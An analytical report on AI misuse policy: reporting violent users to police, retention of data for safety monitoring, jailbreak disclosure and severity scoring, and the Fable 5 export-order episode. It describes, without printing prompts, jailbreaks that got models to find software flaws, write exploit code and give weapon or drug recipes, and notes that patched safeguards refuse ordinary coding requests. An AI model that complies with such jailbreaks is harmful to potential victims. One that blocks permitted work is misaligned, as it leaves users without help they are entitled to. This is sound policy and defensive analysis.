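OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account and staff had then reviewed it. They considered telling the police but found no "credible and imminent planning", which the company's rule required for a report. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, and that management decided against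 a report although some of them wanted one. Edelson is a law firm campaigning against OpenAI's conduct, so its account is partisan. OpenAI didn't specify what the user had written when it confirmed the ban (CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026)), so it is hard for outsiders to judge the decision.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government says company representatives had a previously planned meeting with its officials the day after the shooting and didn't mention the account. The company asked for a police contact the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

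O'Leary's letter sets out what OpenAI changed or promised to change:

- A report to police no longer requires the user to have discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases.
- The company will set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It will improve its detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name.
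- It will periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.
- ChatGPT will direct people in distress to local sources of help.

O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI would report the same account to the police under its new rules. But the company had started revising its rules "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention any attempt to apply the new criteria to accounts banned under the old ones. Reviewing those accounts might have led OpenAI back to this one before the attack. Whether a report would have prevented the attack is unknown, because that depends on what the police could legally have done and what they would have found.

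### When to tell the police

The old rule required an imminent risk, which makes sense for someone who is about to act. It works poorly when the company bans an account, because the company then loses sight of the person. If they get worse over the next eight months, the company won't see it unless they return and it recognises them.

OpenAI was cautious because unnecessary reports can do harm, for example when police arrive unannounced at a young person's home. There could be many such visits. To use invented figures, suppose staff confirm that 20,000 accounts a year contain disturbing violent content, and 20 of those users go on to attack someone. If the company reports them all, police will look into 999 harmless people for every attacker. If it reports only the 500 most worrying and these include 10 of the attackers, police will look into 49 harmless people for each one, but the other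 10 attackers will go unreported. Real figures would help a government decide which rule it wants.

The best threshold for reporting a threat also depends on what happens after the report. A call from a threat assessment specialist does much less damage than a visit from armed officers, so weaker evidence can justify a report that leads only to a call. A reasonable policy would be to report credible threats even when they aren't imminent, but only after a trained person has read the conversation in context to rule out cases such as a novelist's murder scene, and to send only the relevant passages. A global company can't use the same rule everywhere, because in some countries the police would use such reports against critics of the government.

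### The privacy cost

A company has to check what its users ask if it wants to stop stalkers from using its model to find someone's address. The same checks cover people who ask about an illness, a divorce or a crime committed against them. If the company stores a stalker's conversation that contains the address, it also creates another copy of the address.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept everything customers send to its Fable and Mythos models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days. The change mainly affected businesses that had agreements with Anthropic to store nothing, because it already kept consumers' conversations. Staff can't read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can if, for example, an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems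 have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

These are sensible limits, but customers still have to trust the company that holds the data. A government can also demand any conversations the company hasn't deleted. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now closely linked.

Business customers objected to the rule, and in September *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was backing away from it. The November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a 30-day default retention period, but eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models for their own internal applications with no retention. This exception lasts until Anthropic introduces a system that runs automated monitoring while the customer keeps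 the data in its own cloud storage. Anthropic may then find it harder to connect one attacker's activity across several customers, because each customer would hold its own records. Ordinary subscribers, whose conversations are often the most personal, don't get this choice.

Keeping user data for 30 days is long enough to find most bursts of attempted jailbreaks, but someone who spreads a project over six months may escape notice. Longer retention would catch more of these people but reduce everyone else's privacy. For most products, a short retention period, extended only for flagged accounts, seems a fair compromise, provided that an outside auditor can check how often staff read the data and why.

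### Switching to another model

Someone who loses an account or is refused by a model can try another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race in which the attacker may give up, be noticed by security staff, or find a model that complies. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no security staff are watching.

The alternatives are getting better. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at agentic work for roughly half the running cost. In August its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai decided to give only selected security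 partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

The main argument for common minimum standards is that if one company blocks a request and its rival answers it, the careful company loses a customer and the victim is no safer. FAR.AI's proposed standard wouldn't require anyone to invent new defences. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers, which would suit a company that has already paid for strong safeguards. But nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so a government would have to apply a standard to open-weight models before release and in the country where the developer works.

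Strong safeguards on the best models are still worthwhile when no substitute can do the same job. Anthropic examined the jailbreak reported in June and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so a refusal by Fable 5 would only have inconvenienced an attacker. If only the most capable model can find a flaw, its refusal may prevent the attack until a less protected model can find it too. Less skilled criminals may have to wait longer, because running a large open-weight model takes money and some expertise.

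These safeguards therefore mostly delay attackers, and the benefit depends on whether defenders use the time. If an unrestricted model matches Mythos in six months, a hospital that gets access in the first week has nearly all of that time to find and repair flaws in its systems, while one that spends four months proving its identity has only two. Anthropic has said that securing the world's computer systems might take years, so slow or overly narrow access programmes can waste much of the safeguards' protection.

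## Handling a reported jailbreak

Safeguards give defenders less time if someone finds a jailbreak and the company is slow to fix it. Outsiders are the first to find many jailbreaks, so a company needs a way to receive their reports and a routine for acting on them.

### From report to repair

1. Receive the report. Staff need the exact prompts, the whole conversation, the model's version and the date. If the answer contains a real person's address or instructions for a weapon, only the people working on the case should be able to open it.
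2. Reproduce it. Staff send the same prompts to the same version of the model. They also make the request plainly, in case the model would have answered anyway.
3. Judge how serious it is. This includes checking whether weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same thing.
4. Patch it, for example by retraining a classifier. If the jailbreak is very serious, the company can restrict access in the meantime.
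5. Check for variants and side effects. Staff try versions of the jailbreak that they didn't use to build the patch, and run ordinary harmless requests to see how many the patch blocks.
6. Disclose it, first to other developers with the same weakness and to the government if the danger is great, and later to the public.

Reproducing a jailbreak can take many tries because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, an employee who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work and may dismiss a true report. The employee would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

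The company can also search its logs for people who used the jailbreak before anyone reported it. Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed one publicly claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. Such a search can miss some uses of a jailbreak, because it relies on software to recognise what the safeguards failed to stop and because the company deletes most of the records after 30 days.

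For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic has promised to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Why reports go nowhere

Someone who finds a jailbreak may have no way to report it to the developer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme.

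Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and got no acknowledgement. They could report a single bad answer but found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute Google's explanation, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples.

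SpaceXAI asks people to email it about problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the message without answering, but a researcher who hears nothing can't tell, and has to decide alone whether to wait, publish or give up.

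Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing a safeguard means asking for forbidden content, which breaks the developer's usage policy. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not apply if the company's reporting programme excludes jailbreaks. Developers also have a legal reason to leave a report unacknowledged. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may explain some of the developers' silence, though they have no direct evidence.

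The third obstacle is secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, it isn't clear whether the researcher is allowed to warn the other companies. Some people refuse to sign and post their findings on X instead.

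There is a good case for some secrecy, because anyone can use a jailbreak that is published before it is fixed. With open-weight models the problem may be permanent. This justifies keeping the prompts and the harmful answers confidential, but not hiding that a company took four months to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

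Anthropic already runs a more open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, although the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cybersecurity differently because of pressure from the US government. Biology has the more restrictive channel, even though Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities they could not find anywhere else. This is odd if the aim is to hear about the worst dangers first. One possible defence is that software makers can repair a flaw once it becomes public, but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a pathogen.

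Eventually, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each fix took. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI directly into CERT/CC's process. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so his organisation might get work from such a system. Still, the proposal addresses a real problem, because companies currently grade reports about their own products.

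### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

Reporting a jailbreak through CERT/CC doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. In April 2025, CERT/CC published an advisory about two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' products (The Hacker News, 2025). One, which its finder named Inception, disguises requests as fiction. CERT/CC listed Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek among the affected products and noted that almost identical wording worked on all of them.

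iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, describes a complaint by a researcher who worked with CERT staff, and links to the magazine IEEE Spectrum as its source. The researcher found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. He says that Anthropic didn't answer his emails about it. He is probably David Kuszmar, whose July article for IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), describes weaknesses shared by nearly all major language models.

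Anthropic had apparently not replied publicly by 5 December, so this account gives only one side. "Resolved" might have meant that the company had fixed the jailbreak or had decided the answers were too harmless to need a fix. The seven jailbreaks together produced recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. A petrol bomb recipe is easy to find elsewhere, and advice on enrichment could range from an encyclopedia summary to something much more dangerous.

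Even so, if identical prompts worked about 20 months after a public advisory, Anthropic either didn't rerun the jailbreak on its newer models, which would have taken very little effort, or saw the result and accepted it. A developer should also tell the reporter which of the two meanings of "resolved" it intends.

### Scoring severity

Much of the disagreement about jailbreaks concerns their severity, which the industry had no common way to measure until the summer of 2026. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

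The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.
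- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

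If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of systems, so the jailbreak would have scored high. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

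This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it can give developers an excuse. If five companies' models have the same weakness, each company can say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing to what the other four already provide. Someone has to look at all five together, which is one reason to want an independent organisation.

Adding the scores also gives odd results. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A famous trick that gives attackers a little help with many tasks might score 1 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 4 for ease and 4 for discoverability, for a total of 12. A confidential jailbreak that gives experts a major new ability against a narrow range of targets might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 6. If the second one leaked and its discoverability score rose to 4, its total would be 10, still below the famous trick's.

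The draft partly deals with this by treating the calculated level as a minimum, which assessors can raise if, for example, the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in common software or no fix will be ready soon. But this does little to stop a company that wants a low result, because the company also chooses the four scores that go into the calculation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert.

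CNAS had proposed four axes of its own in late June, for the US government to use. They overlap with Anthropic's, but not completely.

| CNAS's axis | What it measures | Closest part of the CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one domain, or several domains | Breadth, though only within cybersecurity |
| Depth | Whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent | None |
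| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability and ease of weaponisation |

Depth is the most useful addition. A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer is much less worrying than one that keeps an agent working for the attacker for hours, as happened with the coding agents in the Mexican and European cases. CNAS gives no formula for combining its axes, which makes two assessors more likely to disagree but avoids the problem with adding them.

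Neither scheme suits personal data very well. A jailbreak that reveals one woman's address to her stalker is narrow, and the address may be on a data broker's website, so the jailbreak would score low on most of these axes. A company needs a separate rule for such reports, based on the harm to the person concerned.

### Nineteen days in June

The Fable 5 episode prompted both proposals. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

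Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in Fortune's *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials that night to share its report. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

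On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 1 p.m. in Washington, according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off by 10 p.m.

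Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What each side said

According to CNAS, administration officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities and described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the issue was serious but should be easy to resolve.

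Amazon said little in public. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's rivals. It isn't clear that he expected an export order.

Anthropic called the finding a narrow, potential jailbreak and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also complained that the government had given it no details of the threat. This seems slightly inconsistent with Amazon having told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, but the company may have known about the technique without knowing why the government thought it was so dangerous.

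Most of the outside experts quoted at the time sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic chose to show her the report, though she said the company was not paying her (Willison, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't written the export laws with publicly available AI services in mind.

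The administration had already clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, labelling it a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to The Washington Post, officials were also unhappy about how many organisations had been given Mythos. These disputes don't prove that the order was a pretext, but the two sides already had less trust in each other when they needed to agree on the facts in an afternoon.

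The best evidence on those facts is Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If the comparison is right, the jailbreak added no capability and would be CJS-0 on the scale that Anthropic designed and published after the event. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but Amazon, which found the jailbreak, is helping to draft the scale, and Anthropic says that it worked with Amazon to review the evidence.

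The comparison shows that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous, but it leaves open what the technique would have done with a harder target, such as a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it hasn't described a test that tried to draw them out. The administration's fear was reasonable on the Friday, when nobody had done the comparison, but a few days of testing would have been more proportionate than a 90-minute deadline.

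### Had anyone found a universal jailbreak?

On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Four days earlier, CNAS had written that Fable 5's model card reported a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had developed it for single exchanges within hours, then extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

These statements are consistent because CNAS doesn't call that jailbreak universal. It uses the word in the previous sentence, about GPT-5.5, so the two are easy to confuse. In CNAS's terms, extending the jailbreak to agents increased its depth, but doesn't show how many kinds of request it worked on.

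Anthropic also said that day that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor and reached only into the safety margin. This claim is harder to accept, because a technique that government experts had extended to agents sounds more serious than that. Anthropic may have fixed the vulnerability before the release, or may have counted only reports received afterwards. A company making such a claim should say which jailbreaks it is counting.

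### What the patch achieved

Anthropic patched the safeguards with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is part of the department that had issued the export order. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

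The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic hasn't published a figure for variants, which an attacker would try next. The patch also did little to stop anyone from getting the reported answers, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Only a refusal from Opus 4.8's own safeguards would stop an attacker.

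The new classifier flags ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic hasn't said by how much. The safeguards were already strict before the patch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the original Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

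The patch probably wasn't worth its drawbacks as a security measure, though it helped get the model back online. Moussouris had argued in June that nobody could remove the ability Amazon had found without making the model worse at fixing bugs. By September, Anthropic was letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which is most of what the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do.
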